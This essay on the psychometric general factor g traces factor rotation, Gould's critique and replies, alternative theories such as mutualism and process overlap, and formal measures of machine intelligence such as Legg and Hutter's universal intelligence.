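When factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. With the first pair of columns, tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and so do tests 3 and 4. Tests from different pairs correlate at 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40. Turning the axes replaces loadings of *a* and *b* with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, which gives the second pair of columns. These give the same correlations, with 0.71² + 0.28² = 0.58 within a pair and 2 × 0.71 × 0.28 = 0.40 between pairs.

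On the left, everyone has some amount of general ability and leans towards one kind of test or the other, while on the right there are two abilities and no general one. Testing more people would not help to choose between these descriptions, because both imply the same correlations. Both also explain 58% of the variance, split into 49% and 9% on the left and 29% and 29% on the right. The size of the largest factor therefore depends partly on where the analyst puts the axes. The left position puts as much variance as possible on the first axis, which is also how PCA chooses its first component, while Thurstone's rule favours the right position. Each rule gives a definite answer, but the scores do not determine which rule to use.

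The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, writing in Cato Unbound (2007), compares the axes to latitude and longitude. They can locate any place on a map, but lines running from north-west to south-east would work equally well. Ranking people on such a map again means choosing how much each dimension counts.

### A general factor one level up

On the right side of the table, tests 1 and 2 still have loadings of 0.28 on ability B. These loadings are necessary because tests 1 and 3 correlate at 0.40, and that correlation would be zero if each test depended on only one ability and the two abilities were uncorrelated. To remove the small loadings, the analyst has to tilt the axes towards each other until each passes through its own pair of tests. Each test then has a loading of √0.58, or 0.76, on its own ability and zero on the other, but the two abilities correlate at 0.40/0.58, or about 0.69.

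Thurstone already saw this pattern in 1934, in nine tests that W. P. Alexander of Glasgow had given. The verbal tests formed one cluster and the performance tests, such as mazes and picture puzzles, formed another, with an angle of less than 90 degrees between them. But the abilities in Thurstone's 1938 monograph were uncorrelated. Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, a retrospective review of Gould's book, explains that Thurstone had expected correlated abilities almost from the start but did not yet have a satisfactory method for fitting leaning axes. Thurstone also recalled the psychologist Thorndike warning him that too many innovations in one publication would weaken its effect. His choice of subjects probably mattered too, because university students are a group selected for ability. By 1941, after studying eighth-grade children with Thelma Thurstone,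 he accepted a general factor above the separate abilities.

The calculation treats the abilities as a small battery of tests and factors them again. If A and B depend equally on a higher factor, each has a loading of √0.69, or 0.83, on it. Each test's loading on the higher factor is then 0.76 × 0.83 = 0.63. John Schmid and John Leiman published a general method for dividing each test's variance in this way in 1957. In the example, 40% of the variance comes from the higher factor, 18% from the part of ability A or B that is independent of the higher factor, and 42% from the test alone. The general factor therefore reappears, though it accounts for somewhat less of the variance than the 49% in the first description.

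This result is almost uninformative with only two abilities, because a single positive correlation can always be written as the product of two equal loadings. The higher factor therefore only restates the correlation of 0.69. Three positively correlated abilities will also fit a single higher factor exactly, unless the solution requires an impossible loading above 1. The tetrad condition applies again only when there are four or more abilities, this time to abilities instead of tests, and only then can the data count against a single higher factor.

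### Carroll's three levels and the scheme that followed

John Carroll, an American psychologist drawn into the field by Thurstone's work on verbal abilities, spent years reanalysing data from hundreds of factor-analytic studies. His resulting book, *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), arranged abilities in three levels, or strata. The bottom level contains many narrow abilities, each specific to a kind of task. Gottfredson, in *g Theory*, lists the eight broad abilities of the middle level: fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and language), memory, retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and two kinds of speed. The top level is *g*, the only ability Carroll found to extend over all domains.

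The hierarchy includes both Spearman's general factor and Thurstone's separate abilities, but it gives more weight to the general factor. Gottfredson, a defender of *g*, describes each broad ability as basically *g* plus something specific to its domain, because all eight correlate highly with *g*. She also notes that factor analyses often find *g* and fluid intelligence to be essentially the same. If they are, it is unclear why the hierarchy needs a separate top level, since fluid intelligence is already one of the broad abilities below it. Thurstone had made a similar objection when Spearman gave the perceptual tests a special status.

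Raymond Cattell and John Horn had meanwhile drawn up their own list of broad abilities, starting from the distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence. Horn rejected *g*. In the late 1990s test designers merged their list with Carroll's levels into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) scheme, which has guided the design of several major IQ batteries. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* belongs at the top level, and they use the scheme both with and without it. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities for judging AI systems from CHC.

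### Gould's objection

Gould published *The Mismeasure of Man* in 1981. Much of it is a history of attempts to rank human groups, first by skull size and then by IQ. Gould held that two errors made this misuse possible. One was hereditarianism, the belief that differences in test scores are largely inborn. The other was reification, which in factor analysis meant treating a mathematical axis as a thing in the head, with a location and a quantity, by which people could be placed in a single line. Gould had used factor analysis in his own research on fossils and did not dispute the mathematics.

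Gould objected to that step because correlations do not reveal their causes, and most of them are not causal at all. The first principal component might have a special status if it were the only possible summary of a table of correlations, but there are many ways to place axes among the same arrows. When Thurstone turned the axes, *g* disappeared and the new axes captured exactly as much information as the old ones. Gould concluded that there is no basis for calling *g* a real entity when its presence depends on the analyst's choice of axes. He added that even if everyone accepted *g*, it could have two quite different explanations. Some people might do well on most tests because they were born with better minds, or because they had good schools, enough to eat and books at home.

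Gould knew that when the factor axes are oblique, meaning that the factors correlate, a general factor reappears as a second-order factor. He called this second-order *g* merely a fancier way of acknowledging that mental tests correlate positively, and thought it rarely accounted for more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests.

The book won prizes and a large readership, but most reviews in scientific journals were critical. Jensen (1982), in *The Debunking of Scientific Fossils and Straw Persons*, used the book's own thesis about ideology in science to criticize it. Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley, was himself involved in the dispute, having argued in 1969 that researchers should consider genetic causes for the difference in average IQ between black and white Americans. The existence of a general factor neither supports nor undermines that claim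 because, as Carroll points out, factor analysis does not show whether heredity or environment has more effect on a factor.

### Whether rotation abolishes *g*

Gould was right that the correlations allow both descriptions, but "disappeared" is the wrong word for what happens to *g*. In the four-test example, the general factor equals the sum of abilities A and B divided by √2, so adding each person's two ability scores ranks everyone exactly as the old general score did. The rotation removes the column for the general factor, but the correlation of 0.40 between tests from different pairs remains. It is now expressed through the loadings of 0.28, or through a correlation of 0.69 between the axes if the axes are allowed to correlate. Gould's argument also applies equally to Thurstone's abilities, which vanish when one rotates the axes back.

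Carroll replies that some positions of the axes are better than others. He accepts that a rotation loses no information, and compares this to the many pairs of numbers whose product is 48. But he thinks simple structure is better because it shows more clearly which tests measure which factors. This is a good reason for choosing the axes that are easiest to interpret, but it assumes that abilities really do affect some tests and not others. Carroll also faults Gould, whose book treats factor analysis as though it had ended with Thurstone, for ignoring newer methods. From the 1970s the Swedish statistician Karl Jöreskog and others had developed confirmatory factor analysis, in which a researcher specifies in advance which loadings are zero and then tests whether the data fit. The data can contradict such a model, and researchers can compare a model with *g* at the top to one without it.

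Carroll also notes that factor analysis can recover a general factor from artificial correlations built to contain one. He infers that finding a general factor in real data is reason to think it exists in those data, "however it may eventually be interpreted". That qualification is necessary because Thomson's bonds also yield a general factor.

Gould was mistaken about the size of second-order *g*. Carroll estimates that it typically makes up about half of a cognitive test's common-factor variance, the part it shares with other tests. If the tests have 58% of their variance in common, like the four in the example, second-order *g* accounts for about 29% of the total variance in their scores, which is still far more than the small percentage Gould claimed.

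Gould's other remark about second-order *g* is more defensible. Carroll objects that geometry does not guarantee leaning axes or a general factor, which is true of arrows in general. But if all the tests correlate positively and each depends on only one ability, the abilities must also correlate positively, since nothing else could connect tests of different abilities. Finding a general factor at the second level is then no more of a discovery than finding one at the first. Its size, and whether one such factor is enough for several abilities, have to be found from the data.

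### Whether anyone reified it

Carroll denies that factor analysts treat factors as physical things. He describes a factor as a source of variance, an abstraction like mass or gravity that helps to explain what people observe, and leaves the question of whether it causes anything to further research. He concedes that Spearman may have gone further.

Factor analysts should proceed that way, but not all of them did. Humphreys, a psychologist who took his doctorate in the year of Thurstone's monograph, believed in a general factor. But he avoided the symbol *g* because, he wrote in *Commentary* (1986), most psychologists after Spearman had discussed it as an entity and so repeatedly committed the error of reification. Jensen (1998) dedicates *The g Factor* to Spearman as "the discoverer of *g*" and calls *g* a biologically based variable and a product of evolution. Jensen also writes that being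 able to extract *g* from any large and diverse battery of tests proves its existence, "at least at the level of factor analysis", though positive correlations among the tests are enough to prove it at that level.

Carroll's cautions are close to Gould's position. He grants that the exact nature of *g* depends on the battery of tests, and reports that specialists still disagreed about whether it was one indivisible trait or a composite of several. Jensen (1986) gives the usual reply to the first point, that large and varied batteries yield nearly the same factor. This similarity cannot settle whether *g* is one trait or several, because that is a question about causes.

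### Evidence from outside the correlation matrix

Turkheimer's comparison with the map also suggests how a defender of *g* might answer Gould. Latitude has a physical basis in the axis on which the Earth spins. Nobody could find that axis from a table of distances between cities, but it affects the climate and the length of the day. Similarly, evidence other than test scores might fit one set of factor axes better than another.

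Suppose a brain measurement correlates at 0.4 with the general factor in the four-test example and not at all with the contrast. It then correlates at 0.28 with both ability A and ability B. Thurstone's turned axes can describe this finding, but they make the two equal correlations look like a coincidence. If the measurement correlated with A and not with B, his axes would give the simpler account.

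Biological evidence gives some support to both *g*, at the top of the hierarchy, and the broad abilities in the middle. Jensen reported that *g* is related to brain size, the speed of nerve conduction and the brain's use of glucose, and he spent many years studying its relation to reaction times on very simple tasks. Gottfredson adds that the heritability of *g* accounts for nearly all of the heritability of the broad abilities, but she also associates some of those abilities with particular areas of the brain.

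The correlation of *g* with genes and brains answers the charge that *g* is only an artefact of the calculation, since an arbitrary direction among the arrows would not be expected to correlate with either. It is much weaker evidence that *g* has a single cause. According to Gottfredson, no genetic variant has more than a minuscule influence on *g*, nearly every feature of the brain correlates with it to some extent, and *g* emerges from the brain working as a whole. We would expect much the same findings if *g* were a sum of thousands of small, partly inherited elements.

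Jensen also argued from the effects of training, which Thurstone had proposed studying experimentally in 1934. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After months of daily practice, some people could repeat 70 or more, but their IQ did not rise and they could still repeat only about seven letters. In another study, people practised a battery of tasks. The tasks gradually lost much of their loading on *g*, and the differences between people became increasingly specific to each task. Jensen used these results to argue against the view that intelligence is only a stock of learned skills. They are strong evidence against that view, but not against Thomson's theory of bonds, which also predicts narrow gains.

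Jensen's most striking case is Isabel, a girl who lived until the age of six in a dim attic with her deaf-mute mother. When the authorities found her, she could not speak, and her IQ was about 30. Within two years she had gained six years of mental age, after which she developed at an ordinary rate and finished school as an average student. He inferred that her brain had been maturing all along without instruction. But her case, though only a single one, also fits Gould's point about explanations. Deprivation had lowered her performance on everything at once, and ordinary schooling raised it, so a general difference between people can have an environmental cause.

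Defenders of *g* emphasize its practical value. Jensen calls a test battery with high loadings on *g* by far the best predictor of competence, apart from competence already shown in a wide range of activities. Gottfredson finds that the broad abilities usually add little to a prediction, although spatial ability helps in the visual arts and the hard sciences. She also grants that predicting outcomes successfully does not show that what the tests measure caused them.

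An intervention that raised *g* itself would better test whether *g* is a single ability. But Gottfredson sees no compelling evidence that education, brain training, nutrition or drugs have yet raised anyone's maximum level of *g*.

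## Explaining the correlations without a general ability, 2003 to 2019

Nobody can test directly whether *g* is a single ability without an intervention that raises it, so critics have asked whether minds with no general ability could produce the same test scores. Thomson had already shown with dice that they could in principle. After 2003, critics revived his argument with computer simulations and more realistic accounts of how separate abilities might come to correlate.

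### Shalizi's 2,766 abilities

When Shalizi made up random correlations between five invented tests, a single factor explained 47% of the variance on average. According to *g, a Statistical Myth*, *g* typically explains about a third of the variance on real intelligence tests, with a range from a quarter to two thirds.

The random correlations came from no mechanism, so Shalizi also built a simulation in which he knew the causes. He set up a pool of 500 abilities that any test could use. For each of eleven tests, the number in one widely used IQ battery, he randomly chose how many abilities it would use from the pool and how many it would have to itself, with each number between 1 and 500. The first test, for example, used 478 abilities from the pool and had 28 of its own. There were 2,766 abilities in all, each independent of the others and equally variable. Shalizi then gave each of 1,000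 simulated people a random level of every ability. To get a person's score on a test, he added up their levels of the abilities it used, with a little measurement error.

A single factor explained 48% of the variance in these scores, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96. The standard test of whether one factor is enough gave a *p*-value of 0.709, meaning that if one factor were enough, chance would produce deviations from the one-factor model at least this large 71% of the time. An analyst who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt that a general ability produced them. When Shalizi repeated the exercise a thousand times with new draws, the factor explained 29% of the variance on average.

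The "general factor" here is the sum of the 500 shared abilities, only three of which occur in all eleven tests. If a test uses *t* abilities in total and *s* of them are shared, its loading should be about *s*/√(500*t*). For the first test this is 0.95, and the analysis found 0.955. A high loading therefore means only that a test uses many of the shared abilities and few others.

Shalizi argues that factor analysis cannot reveal what caused the correlations, so a large factor is no evidence for a general ability. He compares it to a watch stopped at twelve, which is no evidence that it is noon, though it may be noon. His conclusion is narrower than his title suggests, because he accepts that a single variable might drive nearly all mental performance. He doubts this on other grounds, chiefly that neuroscience and cognitive psychology suggest the mind is made of many specialised processes.

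A sum of many partly inherited abilities, like the factor in this simulation, is heritable, so the heritability of *g* also does not show whether a general ability exists. Shalizi gives the example of adding a person's height to the level of certain fats in their blood. The total is meaningless, but it is heritable because height and blood fat levels are both heritable.

Shalizi acknowledges that his simulation fits a single factor too well. Real batteries such as the Wechsler tests fail the check that his invented one passed. He offers the simulation as a counterexample to an inference, not as a theory of how people think.

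### Dimensions and straight lines

Turkheimer made a related point in his 2007 Cato Unbound essay. He argued that defenders of *g* confuse whether the correlations between tests are positive with how many dimensions it takes to explain them. He imagined two unrelated abilities, *h* and *i*, and a set of tests that each require some of both, as in the earlier example of Thurstone's rotation. The tests would all correlate positively, but it would take two numbers to describe each test-taker.

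The argument is sound, but it depends on every test needing both abilities. A test of *h* alone would have no correlation with a test of *i* alone. If the mind did consist of two unrelated abilities, somebody would probably have written a pure test of each by now, and the zero correlation between them would have shown that the abilities were unrelated.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on probability and risk, objects to the use of correlation itself. Taleb (2019) reports in *IQ is largely a pseudoscientific swindle* that IQ explains effectively none of the differences in people's income and wealth. His technical argument is that a correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and can mislead badly when the true relation is curved. If an IQ test detects serious disability but cannot tell an average person from a gifted one, the low scorers can produce a high correlation by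 themselves. On the page *IQ is largely a pseudoscientific swindle (Argument Closed)*, Taleb puts the correlation at about 90% when two variables move together only half the time.

A simple case gives nearly that figure. Suppose performance equals the test score for everyone below average and is the same for everyone above average. If scores follow a bell curve, the overall correlation is 0.86, even though performance in the upper half does not vary with the score.

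This is a good reason to plot the data before trusting a correlation, but a curved relation between two tests can also make one ability look like two. For example, an easy test might separate only people below average, and a hard test only people above it. If one ability determines both scores, their sum ranks everyone perfectly. Yet the two tests correlate at only 0.47, and PCA assigns 27% of the variance to a second component, although there is no second ability. Methods that assume linear relations can therefore overestimate the number of dimensions as well as underestimate it.

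### Batteries built to avoid *g*

Shalizi also claimed that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists design them to. Anyone who writes a new test checks it against the old ones and discards it if it does not agree with them. If that were the whole explanation, a designer who ignored *g* should find many correlations near zero.

A pseudonymous reply, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, collects cases in which test designers ignored *g* or tried to get rid of it. The 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery has 29 tests, which its makers meant to measure nine broad abilities and no general one. All 406 correlations between the tests are positive, ranging from 0.046 to 0.728. When Carroll reanalysed the data, *g* accounted for 59% of the tests' shared variance, more than the other nine factors combined. The makers of another battery, the Cognitive Assessment System, rejected *g* and set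 out to measure four separate processes. Timothy Keith and colleagues (2001) compared it with a later Woodcock-Johnson edition and could not statistically distinguish the two batteries' general factors.

The psychologist J. P. Guilford, who believed there were as many as 160 separate abilities, reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations in his studies were no different from zero. But most of his subjects were university students, and selecting people for ability weakens correlations. George Alliger (1988) corrected for this and found positive correlations throughout.

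Even tasks from outside the testing tradition fit the pattern. Jean Piaget devised puzzles to study how children's thinking develops and had no interest in ranking the children. Lloyd Humphreys and colleagues (1985) gave 27 of these puzzles to 150 children and found a general factor with loadings from 0.32 to 0.80, closely related to IQ. (The sample included an unusually large number of children with mild learning disabilities, which inflates the correlations.)

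The most impressive evidence comes from a Minnesota study of twins raised apart. The twins and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three batteries by different authors. All 861 correlations were positive, including those between tests from different batteries, which no designer could have arranged. In *Just One g* (2004), Wendy Johnson and colleagues extracted a general factor from each battery. According to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, they found the three factors statistically indistinguishable. *Still Just 1 g* (2008) found the same with five batteries and a different sample.

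These findings refute the claim that the positive manifold is an artefact of test design and the suspicion that each battery has its own *g*. Shalizi was wrong to write that factors from different batteries would agree only "by sheer luck".

They do not show that *g* is a single ability, however, because Shalizi's simulation would pass the same test. If one split his eleven tests into two batteries, both batteries' factors would estimate the sum of the 500 shared abilities, so apart from chance they would correlate perfectly. Any theory in which all tests draw on one common pool gives this result, whether the pool holds one ability or thousands.

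IQ batteries with identical factors can still produce different scores, because each score also includes measurement error and whatever is specific to its tests. According to the same reply, total scores on different batteries typically correlate at about 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, two batteries with that correlation will rank two randomly chosen people in opposite orders in about one case out of five.

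### Abilities that help each other grow

If the correlations are a fact about people, they need an explanation. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. They call this mutualism. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child find better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make the memory more efficient.

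The model comes from ecology. Suppose that some lakes are better than others in every respect: cleaner water, more plants, more kinds of fish. A biologist would not need a "lake factor" to explain this, because species in a lake can support one another. Van der Maas and colleagues describe the growth of each ability with an equation that ecologists use for such populations:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

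Here *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i* and *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows. *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach without help from other abilities, which depends on things like the size of the relevant brain system, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. The first term makes the ability grow quickly and then level off, and the second adds the help from the other abilities. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so the final level depends on the limits and the help, not on a child's growth rates or starting levels.

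With only two abilities, which help each other by the same amount *m*, the correlation is easy to derive:

1. At the end of growth, *x*₁ = *K*₁ + *mx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *mx*₁.
2. Solving these gives *x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *mK*₂)/(1 − *m*²) and *x*₂ = (*K*₂ + *mK*₁)/(1 − *m*²).
3. Let the limits be independent of each other, each with variance 1. Both abilities then have a variance of (1 + *m*²)/(1 − *m*²)², and their covariance is 2*m*/(1 − *m*²)².
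4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, or 2*m*/(1 + *m*²).

When the coupling *m* is 0.3, the correlation between the two abilities is 0.55. The coupling has to stay below 1, or growth never stops. A person whose first limit is two points above average and whose second is average will be 2.2 points above average in the first ability and 0.66 points above average in the second. The first principal component explains 78% of the variance, and it ranks people by *K*₁ + *K*₂, the sum of two unrelated limits.

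Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, independent limits and a weak coupling of 0.05 between every pair. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. They then removed the coupling and gave people correlated limits, which amounts to building in a general factor, and the results looked almost the same. With coupling, an ability's own limit accounted for 71% of its variance, but the small contributions from the other fifteen were enough to produce the correlations.

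Mutualism can also reproduce the layered pattern of real test scores, which Shalizi's simulation could not do. When the researchers divided the sixteen abilities into four groups, with a coupling of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them, fitting the scores required four correlated factors with a general factor above them. The correlations stayed mostly positive even when some abilities hindered others.

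Under this model, people with the same *g* need not share any particular trait. One may have exceptionally high limits in memory, another in language, and a third may just have no low limits. A high loading on *g* is equally ambiguous, because the ability with the highest loading was the one that helped the others most in one simulation and the one that received the most help in another.

In Thomson's theory, tests correlate because each one measures several bonds at once, and tests that measured each bond separately would not correlate at all. Mutualism holds instead that the abilities themselves have become correlated by adulthood, so better tests would not remove the correlations.

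### A bottleneck that many tests share

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, kept Thomson's idea that tests overlap but made the overlap less random. They started from executive processes, which people use to keep a goal in mind, suppress a tempting wrong answer or switch between rules. Nearly every test item requires some of these, along with processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes.

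One of their examples is the series 2, 4, 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as possible next numbers. The obvious answer, 16, is not on the list. To find the correct answer, 14, a person has to suppress the doubling rule and notice that the gaps grow by two. A puzzle with shapes may also require people to suppress an obvious rule, and scores on the two puzzles will then correlate even though only one involves numbers.

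Their formula for the chance of solving an item treats each kind of process as a separate hurdle. Strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another verbal process, but it cannot make up for an executive failure, so the chances of clearing the hurdles multiply. Take two people who are equally good with words and equally good with shapes. Each has a 0.8 chance of clearing the verbal part of a verbal item, and a 0.4 chance of clearing the spatial part of a spatial item. Only their executive processes differ:

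| | Executive part | Verbal item | Spatial item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person A | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Person B | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Person B does worse on both items. B's advantage with words also shows much less, since the gap between the two items is 12 points for B and 36 for A. Weak executive processes therefore hide a person's specific strengths, so tests should correlate more strongly among people with low scores. Spearman reported this pattern in 1927 and many later studies found it too, though van der Maas and colleagues point out that others did not.

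An experiment by the psychologist John Duncan shows that the bottleneck can have a sharp threshold. People watched two streams of letters and digits, read out the letters from one side, and had to change sides when a particular sign appeared. Some never changed sides, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. This happened to almost everyone who scored below 85 on a test of reasoning with unfamiliar problems and to almost nobody who scored above 100, a nonlinear relation of the kind Taleb warned about.

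Psychologists measure executive processes with working-memory tasks, in which a person remembers a list while doing something else. Kovacs and Conway cite two reviews that put the correlation between such tasks and fluid intelligence at 0.72 and 0.85. A varied battery averages out the specific processes and leaves mostly executive ones, which is how the theory explains why *g* and fluid intelligence are so hard to tell apart in factor analyses. In a conference paper, Kovacs and Conway report that scores simulated from their model, which contains no single general ability, fit a hierarchy with *g* at the top.

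Executive processes used in nearly every test could be seen as a general ability under another name. A published reply, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016), takes that side in its title. The disagreement is about whether there is one executive process or several. Kovacs and Conway argue for several, because tests of different executive processes often correlate only weakly. If they are right, "general ability" is a label for a handful of separate processes that most tests need. That is much closer to Spearman's theory than Thomson's theory of thousands of bonds was.

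### An index or a cause

The difference between causal *g* and statistical *g* is an example of the more general distinction between reflective and formative models, which Kovacs and Conway take from Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden (2003). In a reflective model, a quantity causes its measurements, as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer. This makes sense only if the quantity exists apart from the measurements. In a formative model, the measurements make up the quantity, as share prices make up the Dow Jones average.

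In process overlap theory, verbal and spatial ability cause test scores, and *g* is an index of those abilities. Kovacs and Conway (2019) also interpret IQ as an index. Similarly, *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* concludes that if mutualism is right, there is no point in looking for *g* itself in the genes or the brain.

The distinction also affects whether a ranking can be wrong. If *g* is a cause, some weightings of the tests measure it better than others, and a battery with poor weights ranks people in the wrong order. If *g* is an index, the weights are part of its definition, so two researchers who use different weights have two different indices and neither has made a mistake.

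### Sums that are real

A quantity can be real even if it is made of many independent parts. Gas pressure is the standard example. In a box of volume *V* that holds *N* molecules of mass *m*, the pressure on a wall is *Nm*/*V* times the average squared speed of the molecules in the direction of the wall. No single molecule has a pressure, and the molecules move almost independently. Yet the force on a piston is the pressure times the piston's area, and engineers have to account for pressure when they design boilers.

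Defenders of *g* have used several such comparisons. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* gives the example of height, which is the sum of many bone lengths but still a single dimension on which people differ. In *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, the blogger dynomight (2021) found that most tests of physical fitness correlate positively too. It is reasonable to call one person fitter than another, even though nobody supposes that a single number in the body controls both grip strength and balance. A commenter on the post compared *g* to temperature, which has the same effects whether sunlight, friction or a chemical reaction raised it.

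These comparisons show that "myth" is the wrong word for *g*, but they give less support to the claim that *g* explains the test scores. Two boxes of gas at the same pressure push equal pistons with almost exactly equal force, so someone who knows the pressure can ignore the molecules. In Shalizi's simulation, however, people with the same value of the general factor still differ greatly on particular tests. On the test with the lowest loading, 83% of the variance remains among them. Height raises another difficulty, because a sum can have effects without causing its own parts. Being tall causes people to hit their heads on low doorways, but it does not cause them to have long legs. Similarly, *g* could predict examination results well without being the reason vocabulary correlates with arithmetic.

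Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) found that *g* at age eleven accounted for about 59% of the differences in pupils' mathematics examination results some five years later, and for 18% in art and design. All the theories in this section are compatible with those figures.

### Evidence that could separate the theories

Collecting more correlations between test scores will not by itself settle whether a general ability explains them. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn concluded that no statistical analysis can distinguish Thomson's model from a model with *g*, and a mutualism model with equal couplings gives the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) argue that research on individual differences needs to be combined with research on how thinking works, through models of the mechanisms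 involved.

Both sides cite brain damage as outside evidence. An injury can destroy spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, even though the two correlate in the population. Kovacs and Conway treat this as evidence against the idea that people use one general ability for both. Jensen treated it as evidence against Thomson's theory, because destroying the bonds behind one test should also lower scores on every test that shares them. He pictured two electric motors with one power supply. A weak supply slows both, but a fault in one motor leaves the other running. On this view, *g* is a quality that all parts of the brain share, such as speed or efficiency, and not a process that people use. Selective damage does not refute that version of *g*, nor does it refute mutualism, since abilities that strengthened each other during childhood may work separately afterwards.

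Under mutualism, the correlations between abilities should be weak in infants and get stronger with age. Susan Rose and colleagues (2005) found much lower correlations in babies of seven and twelve months than are usual in older children. Nancy Bayley's long-running study, published in 1949, found essentially no relation between test results in the first three years and at eighteen. Van der Maas and colleagues say that a strong *g* in infancy would be a problem for their theory. But their simulation with correlated limits and no mutual help also produced correlations that rose with age, so the infant data do not favour mutualism over every version of *g*.

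Genetic evidence is harder to explain with mutualism. Robert Plomin and Frank Spinath (2004) reported that the genetic influences on different mental abilities correlate at close to 1, so the genes that affect one ability mostly affect the others too. In the basic mutualism model, each ability's limit has its own genes. If heredity matters equally for every limit, the genetic influences on two abilities correlate only as strongly as the abilities themselves, which is about 0.5 in the sixteen-ability simulation. To get close to 1, the model needs much stronger coupling or limits that share genes. Van der Maas and colleagues had to add small genetic correlations between the limits to explain why tests with higher loadings on *g* are more heritable, and they admit that such correlations undermine the idea of the model.

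The search for a physical basis of *g* has so far favored the critics. Van der Maas and colleagues say that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*, and nobody has found one. The condition of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, is among the more promising candidates, but according to Kovacs and Conway it explains only 10% of the variance in *g*. They also cite Richard Haier and colleagues (2009), who found that the brain regions associated with *g* depend partly on which tests are used to calculate it. This is hard to reconcile with a single cause, because the *g* factors from different test batteries agree closely.

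Following the same children over time is a more direct way to test whether abilities improve each other. If mutualism is right, children with large vocabularies should later improve more in reading, and good readers should gain more vocabulary. Reviews published in 2020 by Peng, Kievit and others describe such two-way effects between vocabulary and reading, and between motivation and performance. They show that the mechanism exists, but not that it is strong enough to produce the whole positive manifold.

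An experiment that improved one ability and then measured the others would come closest to deciding between a general ability and mutualism. If training cannot change general ability, improving one ability should not improve the others, and Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme (2013) found no such gains when they reviewed studies of working-memory training. Mutualism predicts a small gain. In the sixteen-ability simulation, raising one ability by six points and holding it there raises each of the others by one point. If training improved an ability by half a standard deviation, a trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on any one of the other abilities.

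## Formulas for the intelligence of any agent, 2007 to 2021

A factor or principal component summarises how the members of a group differ, so nobody can calculate one from a single mind. Psychologists can compare any person with a large sample of others, but choosing a comparison group for a machine is much harder. Developers can copy a program a thousand times or replace it next month, and a chess computer, a dog and a language model do not belong to any natural group. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to define intelligence by what an agent can do, without comparing the agent to a population.

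### A sum over every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' definitions of intelligence, condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed this definition mathematically.

In each cycle, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the total reward in any one environment cannot exceed 1. In one example, the environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward in every cycle. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next cycle earns sixteen times as much as resting would have. An agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom.

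The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer can simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

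The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, which IQ tests also reward. If a test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The sum also counts a reward of 0.5 equally in any two environments of equal complexity. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) points out that this assumes environments are commensurable.

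The sum is finite because no environment contributes more than its weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Each weight is the probability of writing a particular program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 2^(−*n*) for a program of *n* bits. Legg and Hutter use a type of computer on which no complete program is the beginning of another. A series of tosses can therefore start with at most one program, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

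However, nobody can calculate the score, because no program can calculate *K*. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those take a very long time to finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which are which. A search can keep finding shorter programs but cannot in general confirm that it has found the shortest. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore describe the measure as only asymptotically computable and look for a practical substitute.

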